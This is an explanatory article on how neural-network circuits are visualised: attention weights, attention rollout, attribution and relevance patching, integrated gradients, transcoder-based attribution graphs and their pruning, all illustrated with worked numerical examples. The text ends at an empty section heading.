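# Visualising Gradient and Information Flow in Neural Network Circuits

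## What is a flow picture of a neural network?

A flow picture of a neural network is a diagram in which nodes represent parts of the network and the lines between them show how strongly one part affects another. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers design the procedure that sets the weights, but nobody chooses the individual values, and reading them would not be enough to explain why the network produced a certain output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that looks for such explanations in the values the network computes between input and output, and flow pictures are one of its main tools.

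*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and traced how units that respond to simple curves feed units that respond to more complex shapes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the attribution graph, which much of the recent work uses or disputes.

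### The transformer as a graph

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

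A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much it draws from that position and each earlier one. It then uses these weights to mix the vectors from those positions, transforms the mixture, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It maps the vector to a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron's value, and projects the result back into the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token.

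Each part only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector, everything the attention heads wrote at that position, and everything the MLPs wrote there. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) single out this additive structure as one reason transformers lend themselves to mechanistic analysis. This structure lets a researcher treat the parts as nodes and ask what each contributed.

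Elhage and colleagues expanded the equation for a model with one attention layer and no MLP into a sum of end-to-end paths. One path runs straight from the present token to the output and captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The others each pass through one head. Once the attention patterns are known, this graph is exact, because it only rearranges the model's arithmetic. MLPs can't be split into separate paths in the same way, because a non-linear function's response to two inputs together is not the sum of its responses to each alone. Elhage and colleagues mostly left MLPs out, which they called a major weakness of their work.

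### Two uses of "gradient flow"

When exact paths can't be computed, most methods use derivatives to assign numbers to the lines. The derivative of one quantity with respect to another is the rate at which the first changes when the second changes by a tiny amount. Suppose *b* = 3*a* and *c* = 5*b* + *a*. If *a* rises by 0.01, then *b* rises by 0.03, and *c* rises by 0.15 through *b* and by 0.01 directly. The total rise in *c* is 0.16, so its derivative with respect to *a* is 16. In any network, multiplying the derivatives along each route and adding the results gives the overall derivative.

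A large network has too many internal values to nudge one at a time. The backward pass computes the derivative of a chosen output with respect to every earlier value together. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the output to the input, combining the local derivative of each part with the derivatives already computed for later parts. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

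People call this backward passage of derivatives "gradient flow" (a gradient is a collection of derivatives), and they use it for two different purposes. In training, they take derivatives of the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted a token in the training text. The training program uses the derivative with respect to each weight to shift that weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. "Poor gradient flow" usually means that the derivatives shrink to almost nothing on their way back, so the early layers hardly learn. A chart of gradient sizes by layer can reveal this problem, but it does not explain how the trained network answers a question.

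Analysis takes place after training, when the weights are fixed. The researcher picks an output, such as the logit for one next token, runs the backward pass and keeps the derivatives of that output with respect to internal values. Saliency maps for image classifiers are an early example. Barez and colleagues describe them as sending derivatives back to the pixels to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each one. Multiplying the derivative for a neuron or other part of the network by that part's value on the same input gives an attribution, a number that credits some of the output to that part. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this to score individual neurons in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Their method needs one backward pass, and in almost all their comparisons it beat an older technique, integrated gradients,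 which they ran with ten backward passes.

The derivative is fast to compute, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes around the values from one run. It may poorly predict the effect of removing the part altogether. Arora and colleagues also altered the backward pass so that it treated several non-linear operations as if they were linear.

The arrows in most flow pictures point from input to output and show information flow, the passage of content through the network. The numbers on the arrows often come from derivatives, which are calculated in the opposite direction, from output to input. "Gradient flow" also has a separate meaning in mathematics, where it refers to an idealised form of training in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth curve.

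### Neurons, features and replacement models

A readable graph also needs nodes that a person can understand. Whole heads and whole MLPs are too coarse, because each plays many unrelated roles across different texts. Single neurons are finer units, but they can still be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A line into this neuron might concern cats or cars, and the ambiguity multiplies along the graph. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the line between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

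The usual explanation is superposition, in which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis in the case of large language models. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so such neurons alone do not establish superposition. Still, if concepts are spread out like this, the feature is a better node than the neuron. A feature is a learned direction or unit that is active on a recognisable kind of input.

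To find features, researchers train a second, smaller system on the model's internal values. The first popular kind was the sparse autoencoder, which takes the activity at one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few active features. It can supply features on both sides of an MLP, but it doesn't explain how the MLP turns one set into the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates a feature after it. The experimenter would still not know whether English surnames do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

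Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has many more units than the MLP, but most are inactive on any one token. Each unit is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. The transcoder then scales the decoder vector by that activation and adds it to the output. Training penalises the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, and it also penalises activity, which keeps the active features few. One feature's direct contribution to a later feature is then its activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by a fixed number. One transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, an early open model, takes its strongest direct input from the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname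 endings, mostly Polish. Transcoders make these connections easier to trace, and their features seem to lose little clarity. In a blind rating on Pythia-410M, another small open model, they found a pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

A replacement model is a copy of a model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later MLP layers, whereas those of an ordinary, per-layer transcoder write to only one. On an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, their largest version, with ten million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong. To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoders missed and hold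 the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their values from the original run, so that the patched version reproduces the original's output exactly. The outputs would match even if the two models computed them by different steps, so the match is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the graph describes the steps that the original model takes.

Researchers now disagree about whether all this machinery is necessary. Arora and colleagues measured neurons inside the MLP, before it projects its result back into the stream, which earlier comparisons had not done. On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"), about 200 of these neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, putting them on a par with sparse-autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*,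 then examined 13 public transcoders for models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, roughly half the feature activity came from features that nearly copy a single neuron, and the remaining features varied more between training runs.

Neurons still do worse than transcoder features in some cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its weaker ones still mix unrelated things. They also looked for units that fire on one particular two-word phrase, and found transcoder features that did this for about three quarters of the phrases, but neurons for almost none. Transcoders therefore seem to have the greatest advantage for narrow concepts, and perhaps in early layers. Elsewhere, their advantage looks smaller than most people assumed when the first attribution graphs appeared.

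### The attribution graph

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out some behaviour. Drawn as a graph, it has the parts for nodes and the connections for edges. An attribution graph is the version of this for one prompt and one predicted token. It has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the features active on the prompt, with a separate node for each token position at which a feature is active
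- the logits of likely next tokens
- error nodes, which stand for the activity that the transcoders failed to reproduce

An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another in the replacement model. "Direct" means the effect passes through no other feature, though an attention head may carry it from one position to another. "Linear" means the effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

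One worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". A simplified version of its graph has three nodes. The bottom node is a feature active on the word "Digital", the middle node is a feature that promotes writing a D in the right place in the acronym, and the top node is the logit, or score, for "DAG". One line runs from the bottom node to the middle one, another from the middle to the top, and a third directly from the bottom to the top. All three are positive, so "Digital" raises the score of "DAG" both directly and by raising the letter feature. The full graph has similar routes for "Analytics" and "Group", with many more nodes on each.

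Researchers want such a graph to give them a short list of candidate mechanisms to test. A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a researcher picks out a few routes and turns each into a prediction. If the route through the letter feature is real, suppressing the "Digital" features in the original model should weaken the letter features. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal values. They reversed the sign of the "Digital" features' activations, and the letter features weakened as the graph predicted. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the experiment tests what the heads carried, not why they attended where they did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the same routine for outside researchers, who can trace a graph, annotate and share it, and then test their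 hypotheses by changing feature values. The announcement describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

The main difficulty in reading a flow picture is that its lines look like fixed connections in the network. In the vision circuits of 2020 they nearly were, since each edge was a weight that anyone could look up in the network and was the same for every image. An edge in an attribution graph is the output of a measuring method. It depends on which transcoders were trained and what was held fixed, so with other choices it may move or vanish even though the model has not changed. Ameisen and colleagues graphed the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities, with two kinds of transcoder. The average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The first graph therefore does not show that the model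 solves the analogy in about two steps, because the path length depends on the transcoder.

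## What does the strength of a connection measure?

The strength of a connection can measure an input's derivative multiplied by its value, the change in the output when the input is set to zero, or the input's share of the output. These three measures agree in a linear network. For example, if y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and both inputs are 1, the derivative of y with respect to x₁ times the value of x₁ is 3, setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 3, and x₁'s share of the total of 5 is 3. In a transformer, the three can differ because some steps are non-linear. Other measures don't involve the output. They record only how much one position draws from another, or how closely a vector resembles the sum it belongs to.

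### Attention weights

The simplest pictures draw the attention pattern itself. A head computes a query vector q for the position that is reading and a key vector k for each position it can read from. The weight that position i gives to position j is

α(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) ÷ Σ exp(q(i)·k(j′) / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each vector and the sum runs over every position j′ that i can read from. The weights are never negative, and at each position they add up to 1. Using them as edge strengths assumes that a position matters in proportion to how much the head draws from it. That fails if the head turns the vector at that position into something close to zero, or if nothing in the later layers uses what the head wrote.

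Two 2019 papers disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing the weights after training, one example at a time, doesn't show that a trained model would ever use the alternatives. They added that one explanation can be good even if others exist. Much of the disagreement was about the word "explanation", which can mean the actual cause of an output or a plausible account of it.

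In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) agreed with one side that attention should not be equated with explanation, and with the other that it can still support meaningful interpretations. Most evidence from transformers suggests that raw attention weights are a poor measure of importance. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, after training it to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They scored each attention weight by how strongly the prediction responded to it as all the weights in the layer increased from zero to their actual values. In one head, the marker that separates the two sentences had large attention weights but low scores. The link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other received most of the credit for a prediction of "contradiction".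 Accuracy collapsed when the two highest-scoring heads were removed from every layer, and average attention weight was a much poorer guide to which heads mattered.

Later flow methods mostly avoid the argument by using the attention weight to describe where a head reads and separately measuring the effect of what it reads.

Raw weights have a further problem in deep layers. By then the vector at a position holds content from many tokens, so a large weight on the position is not a large weight on the word printed there. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the heads of a layer into one matrix W and then mix in the identity matrix I, to allow for the residual stream:

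A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, layer by layer. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the strength of the connection between a token and a later position is the sum over all paths that join them. This assumes that content mixes in exactly these proportions, that half of it always arrives through the residual stream, and that MLPs don't redirect it.

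Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass between the two points. A path with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 has a strength of 0.3 under rollout, but under attention flow it can carry 0.5, the capacity of its narrowest pipe. The capacities of different paths can't simply be added, because two paths may share a pipe. The maximum flow is an upper limit on the amount that actually travels between the points.

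To compare the measures, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They then blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. Rollout and attention flow had almost no advantage on a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where all three measures had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 with derivative-based scores. In both models, each position could attend to tokens before and after it. In a model whose positions cannot attend to later tokens, early tokens receive more attention because more positions can attend to them, and both rollout and attention flow need a correction for this.

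### Comparing vectors

A better measure would take account of what a head carries. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, split the output of each head into one vector per source position, α(i, j)·f(x(j)), where f is the head's fixed transformation of the vector x(j). A large attention weight on a vector that f shrinks to nothing then yields a weak edge. The vectors from all the heads, together with whatever was already in the residual stream, add up to a new stream vector y. Ferrando and Voita score each contribution z by how close it lies to y:

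proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The edge weight is each proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. The algorithm starts from the prediction and works downwards, keeping every edge whose weight is above a chosen threshold.

This method needs one run of the model and no second prompt for comparison. It took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method that intervenes on the model. However, an edge measures only resemblance to the next vector, not any effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita recovered most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by intervention, but also several that were active on nearly every prompt, whatever the task. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both approaches, likewise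 reports that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic parts.

### Removing and replacing parts

An intervention measures a part's effect on the output directly. Let a be the part's value, δ the change, and M the chosen measure of the output, often the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. The effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Ablation sets the part to zero or to its average over many texts. Activation patching replaces the part's value with the one it takes when the model runs on a second prompt, which has the advantage of using a value that really occurs on some input. To test a single edge, the researcher sends the altered value to one later part and the original value to all the others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes path patching, which extends this method to a whole route.

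What the number means depends on the second prompt. A standard test, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the patch measures how the model prefers Mary to a random person, which is a different task from naming the right recipient.

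Patching is the usual standard for judging other measures, because it lets researchers observe an effect instead of inferring one. It still assumes that parts can be judged one at a time, and it is slow because every part or edge needs its own run.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It assumes that M changes at a constant rate as the part moves from a to a + δ, so the estimate is the derivative multiplied by the change:

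Δ̂ = (∂M/∂a)·δ

Two forward passes give the values for the two prompts, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. If the replacement value is zero, then δ = −a, and the estimated fall in the output is a·∂M/∂a. This is gradient times activation, so that score also estimates the effect of removing the part. For an edge, the corresponding method multiplies the change in the sending part's output by the derivative with respect to the receiving part's input.

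### Saturation

The constant-rate assumption breaks down when a unit saturates, which means that it has reached a flat stretch where small changes in its input no longer alter its output. A small network makes the consequences easy to calculate:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The expression in brackets equals −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. A tiny change in either input leaves that expression negative, so both derivatives are 0, and so is gradient times input. Setting either input alone to zero raises the expression to 0, and y is still 1. Setting both to zero raises it to 1, and y falls to 0. The two inputs together account for the whole output, but neither the derivatives nor the single removals show this.

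Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂y/∂x(i) along the line

Both inputs rise together from a baseline of zero. In the first half of the path, the bracket is positive and each derivative is 1. In the second half, each derivative is 0. The average is 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5. The credits add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

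| Measure at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in y when this input alone becomes 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct. A picture based on gradients would have no lines, while one based on integrated gradients from zero would have two lines of equal thickness. The equal split also depends on changing both inputs along a straight path. If x₁ rose to 1 before x₂ changed, x₁ would get all the credit.

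Applying the method inside a network also requires choosing what to vary, and Arora and colleagues list several versions in use. One moves the model's inputs from their baseline to their actual values and lets the internal values change in response. Another moves an internal value directly, as if it were an input. Hao and colleagues did this with attention weights, using 20 steps to approximate the average. The second version takes more computation for a whole model because it repeats the steps for each layer.

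### The edge in an attribution graph

An attribution graph takes a different way round saturation. Each edge covers only a stretch of the calculation that has been made linear. The weight of the edge from node s to node t is

A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the amount by which one unit of that activation raises the target's value before its activation function. To obtain w, Ameisen and colleagues start from the decoder vectors that s writes into the layers below t. They follow these along every route that consists only of attention heads and the residual stream, and take the dot product of what arrives with the encoder vector of t:

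w(s→t) = Σ D(s, ℓ)·J(ℓ→t)·E(t)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ between the two features. D(s, ℓ) is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ, E(t) is the encoder vector of t, and J is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the stream at layer ℓ reaches t. A backward pass computes J, treating as constants the MLP outputs, the attention patterns, and the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before each layer reads it.

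These constants are the reason that the incoming edges of a feature add up. A feature first computes h(t), the dot product of its encoder vector with the normalised residual stream. The stream is a sum of token vectors, decoder vectors from earlier features, and transcoder errors, some of which arrived from other positions through attention heads. Normally this sum would not split into separate contributions, because the attention weights and the denominators depend on all the contributions jointly. With both fixed, each head only multiplies by constants and each normalisation only divides by one. Transforming the whole sum then gives the same result as transforming each part and adding the results, and a dot product splits in the same way. So, leaving aside any constant bias terms,

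h(t) = Σ A(s→t)

with the sum taken over every node s that feeds t. If three sources contribute 3, 2 and −1, then h(t) is 4.

The edges account for the feature's value before the activation function, but its output can change by quite a different amount. Ameisen and colleagues use a function that outputs h(t) if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Suppose the threshold in this example is 2. Removing the source that contributes 3 leaves h(t) at 1, below the threshold, so the feature's output falls from 4 to 0, which is more than the 3 that the source contributed. In the original model, removing the source could also change the attention patterns that the graph treats as fixed.

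Saturation also affects attribution graphs. If the ReLU unit in the toy network were a feature, it would be inactive at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the graph would leave it out and show no route from the inputs to y.

### Sign and cancellation

A positive edge raises the target's value and a negative edge lowers it. Feature activations are never negative, so the sign of an edge between two features comes from w. The signs multiply along a path. If one feature suppresses a second, and the second lowers the score of "Paris", then the first raises the score of "Paris" along that path.

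Some measures, such as attention weights, are never negative. Information flow routes set negative values to zero, which can hide a substantial effect. Suppose an MLP writes (6, 0) and a head writes (−2, 0), for a total of (4, 0). The MLP's contribution has a proximity of 2. The head's would be −2, so it is set to 0, and the method attributes the whole total to the MLP. Without the head, however, the vector would have been 50% longer.

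Connection strengths can cancel when they have opposite signs. A feature with incoming edges of 5, 3 and −7 has a total of 1, so each edge is several times as large as the value it helps to explain. An edge of 5 may therefore lead to a strong feature or to a weak one whose strong inputs nearly cancel. Routes can cancel too. If an input raises y by 3 through one feature and lowers it by 3 through another, its overall derivative is zero even though both routes are strong. Averaging over prompts can also cancel the effects of a part that helps on half of them and hurts on the rest. For similar reasons, calculations of total influence over many paths usually use absolute values.

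Which effects count also depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used one word, faithfulness, for two different aims: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding every part with a strong effect, including harmful ones. To measure the faithfulness of a circuit, they give every part outside it the value from a second prompt and calculate

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

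where m is the difference between two logits and "nothing" means that all parts have been replaced. They do this for circuits from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. One of their two scores is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards helpful parts. The other is the area between the curve and 1, the level at which the circuit behaves like the full model. A circuit that leaves out the parts that work against the right answer can have a faithfulness above 1. That improves its first score and worsens its second.

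### How accurate are the gradient estimates?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with actual patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. Errors were mostly between 15% and 22% on indirect object identification, but above 40% for every model on factual recall. The factual prompts were a harsher test because the second prompt replaced a real token with a random one.

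Errors of this size can change which parts appear in a picture. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect on indirect object identification. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a picture of the top 20 heads by this estimate would omit it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature, meaning that the derivative changes between a and a + δ. The leading part of the error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If M were a², a patch from a = 1 to a = 3 would raise it by 8. The derivative at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 4. Here δ = 2 and H = 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, which makes up the difference. The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patched part. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the part's own activation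 function, which Zhang and Wang found to be almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the network after it. For MLP neurons, correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

Their own correction requires one more backward pass for each part. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the error for indirect object identification from 20% to 8%, and repeating it over five smaller steps reduced the error to 4%. For factual recall on the same model, the five-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate can also help identify unreliable estimates. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but about two thirds of the flagged estimates were not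 wrong by that much.

Relevance patching, which Arora and colleagues used to score neurons, changes the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants, much as an attribution graph does, and treats an activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. Many recent MLPs multiply two values that both depend on the input. For these products, the method halves the derivative, because multiplying the full derivative by the input would count the product twice. At x = 3, for example, x·x is 9, but the derivative of 6 times the input of 3 is 18.

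Across 100 indirect-object prompts on GPT-2 Large, attribution patching of MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with actual patching, while relevance patching reached 0.956. This is the most dramatic comparison Rezaei Jafari and colleagues highlight. Relevance patching did better than attribution patching across eight models, but the gains were smaller for attention outputs, so a gradient-based picture of MLPs deserves more suspicion than one of attention heads. These results don't apply directly to the edges of an attribution graph. Those edges are exact within the replacement model, and how well they describe the original model depends on the replacement model's mechanistic faithfulness.

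Better estimates of single effects do not always produce better circuits. Arora and colleagues also tested relevance patching on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, and describe it as the best method there. On Llama 3.1, however, its average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.08 (0 is best), the same as for ordinary edge attribution patching. The benchmark's nodes are whole heads and MLPs, so relevance patching may have a greater advantage for finer units, such as neurons.

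Mueller and colleagues found that the version of integrated gradients that moves the inputs generally gave the best circuits. Information flow routes did worse, and on indirect object identification in Llama 3.1 they did worse than a random choice of edges. The benchmark favours methods that use a second prompt, because it also uses one to test the circuits. Surprisingly, exact patching of each edge was not always the best method. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.02 (lower is better), just ahead of the gradient methods at 0.03. In a small Qwen model, it scored 0.49, against 0.15 for edge attribution patching and 0.02 for integrated gradients.

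Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, although a circuit leaves out many edges together. The toy network shows how the second reason could matter. Removing either input alone has an effect of exactly 0, so a researcher who ranked the inputs by exact effects could discard both, and y would fall from 1 to 0. Ranking them by integrated gradients from zero would have kept both.

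## How is a graph with millions of connections cut down to a readable one?

Researchers prune an attribution graph by removing the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output under study. In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, roughly a hundred features are active at each token position and most can affect many later features, so the graph has millions of edges. Pruning with the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

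Many nodes affect the output through other nodes as well as directly, as the "Digital" features do in the acronym example, so a node's direct edge to the logit is a poor guide to whether to keep it. The pruning algorithm instead ranks nodes by influence, the summed strength of all paths from a node to the output.

### Summing the paths

The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
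2. Divide each edge by the sum of all the edges that enter the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1.
3. Multiply these shares along each path, and add up all the paths between each pair of nodes.
4. Rank the nodes by their total influence on the logits. If the graph has several logits, average over them in proportion to their probabilities.
5. Keep the highest-ranked nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence.
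6. Recalculate the shares among the surviving nodes, rank the edges in a similar way, and keep those that hold about 98% of the total.

The third step would take far too long one path at a time, but a matrix can do it all together. Let A hold the shares from step 2, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself multiplies the shares of every pair of consecutive edges and adds the results over the nodes in between, so A² holds the total strength of all two-step paths. A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The influence matrix is

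B = A + A² + A³ + …

Edges only run from earlier parts of the network to later ones, so no path can go on forever and the series ends. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except the identity matrix I. It follows that

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

and the computer only has to invert one matrix.

The first two steps discard the sign of each edge and the size of a feature's total input. If a feature has incoming edges of 5, 3 and −7, their shares are 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47, so the suppressing edge ranks as the most important input, with no record that it suppresses. Because the shares don't depend on the size of the total input, they also don't show whether a signal grew on its way through the network. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values, but that would remove suppressing routes from the ranking.

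### An example with five edges

Suppose a graph has two tokens, T1 and T2, two features, F1 and F2, and one logit, L. Its edges are T1→F1 with weight 6, T2→F1 with 2, T2→F2 with 5, F1→L with 3, and F2→L with −1. F2 is the only feature that lowers the logit.

| Node | Calculation | Influence on L | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| T1 | 6/8 × 3/4 | 0.5625 | 65.6% |
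| T2 | 2/8 × 3/4 + 5/5 × 1/4 | 0.4375 | 87.5% |
| F2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps nodes as long as the running share is no higher than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it keeps F1 and T1 but drops the suppressing feature. L has to stay because it is the node being explained, so the result is a single chain from T1 to F1 to L with only positive edges.

Small differences in the pruning rule change which nodes remain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also builds graphs from transcoder features, keeps the fewest top-ranked nodes that together reach 80%. This keeps T2, because F1 and T1 alone fall short of 80%, but still removes F2. A program that exempted all tokens from pruning to keep the whole prompt visible would produce the same graph here.

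Bringing T2 back makes the graph misleading. If each feature passes on its inputs in proportion, T2 contributes 0.75 to L through F1 (a quarter of F1's effect) and −1 through F2 (all of F2's effect), for a net contribution of −0.25. But in the pruned graph, T2's only route to L runs through F1, and both edges on that route are positive, so a reader would conclude that T2 supports an answer it slightly opposes.

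There is only one logit to explain, but the influences in the table add up to 2 because a path counts towards every node it passes through. The route from T1 through F1, for example, adds to the influence of both. Keeping 80% of the total influence is therefore different from explaining 80% of the logit, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the threshold as a percentage of logit influence only "very roughly speaking". Influences add up to 1 only across the nodes where paths begin, which are the tokens and the error nodes.

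### Pruning the edges and choosing the threshold

An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. A strong edge into an unimportant node can therefore rank below a weaker edge into an important one. The logit has no influence of its own because it has no outgoing edges, so the algorithm uses its probability instead. In the example with T2 restored, F1's share of the logit's input rises from 0.75 to 1 because the logit's other input has been removed. If the logit's probability is 1, the three remaining edges score 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and all of them are needed to reach 98%.

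Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would keep about a hundredth of the edges. Edge pruning would then account for the remaining factor of about five. Both reductions vary with prompt length.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. They show the effect of this choice by pruning the graph for another invented acronym at four node thresholds. Completeness, in the last column, is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for.

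| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. There is no obvious place to stop. A graph with 27 nodes fits on a page, but it omits the sources of more than 40% of the important inputs.

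Outside researchers can set the pruning thresholds themselves with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) that uses the same algorithm. Their example keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. By default, the library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. This affects which nodes are kept, because a feature that raises the logits of every plausible answer can rank highly without helping the model choose between them. A user interested in that choice can instead trace the difference between two logits.

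A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually pick out the paths that interest them and group similar features into supernodes.

### Completeness and replacement

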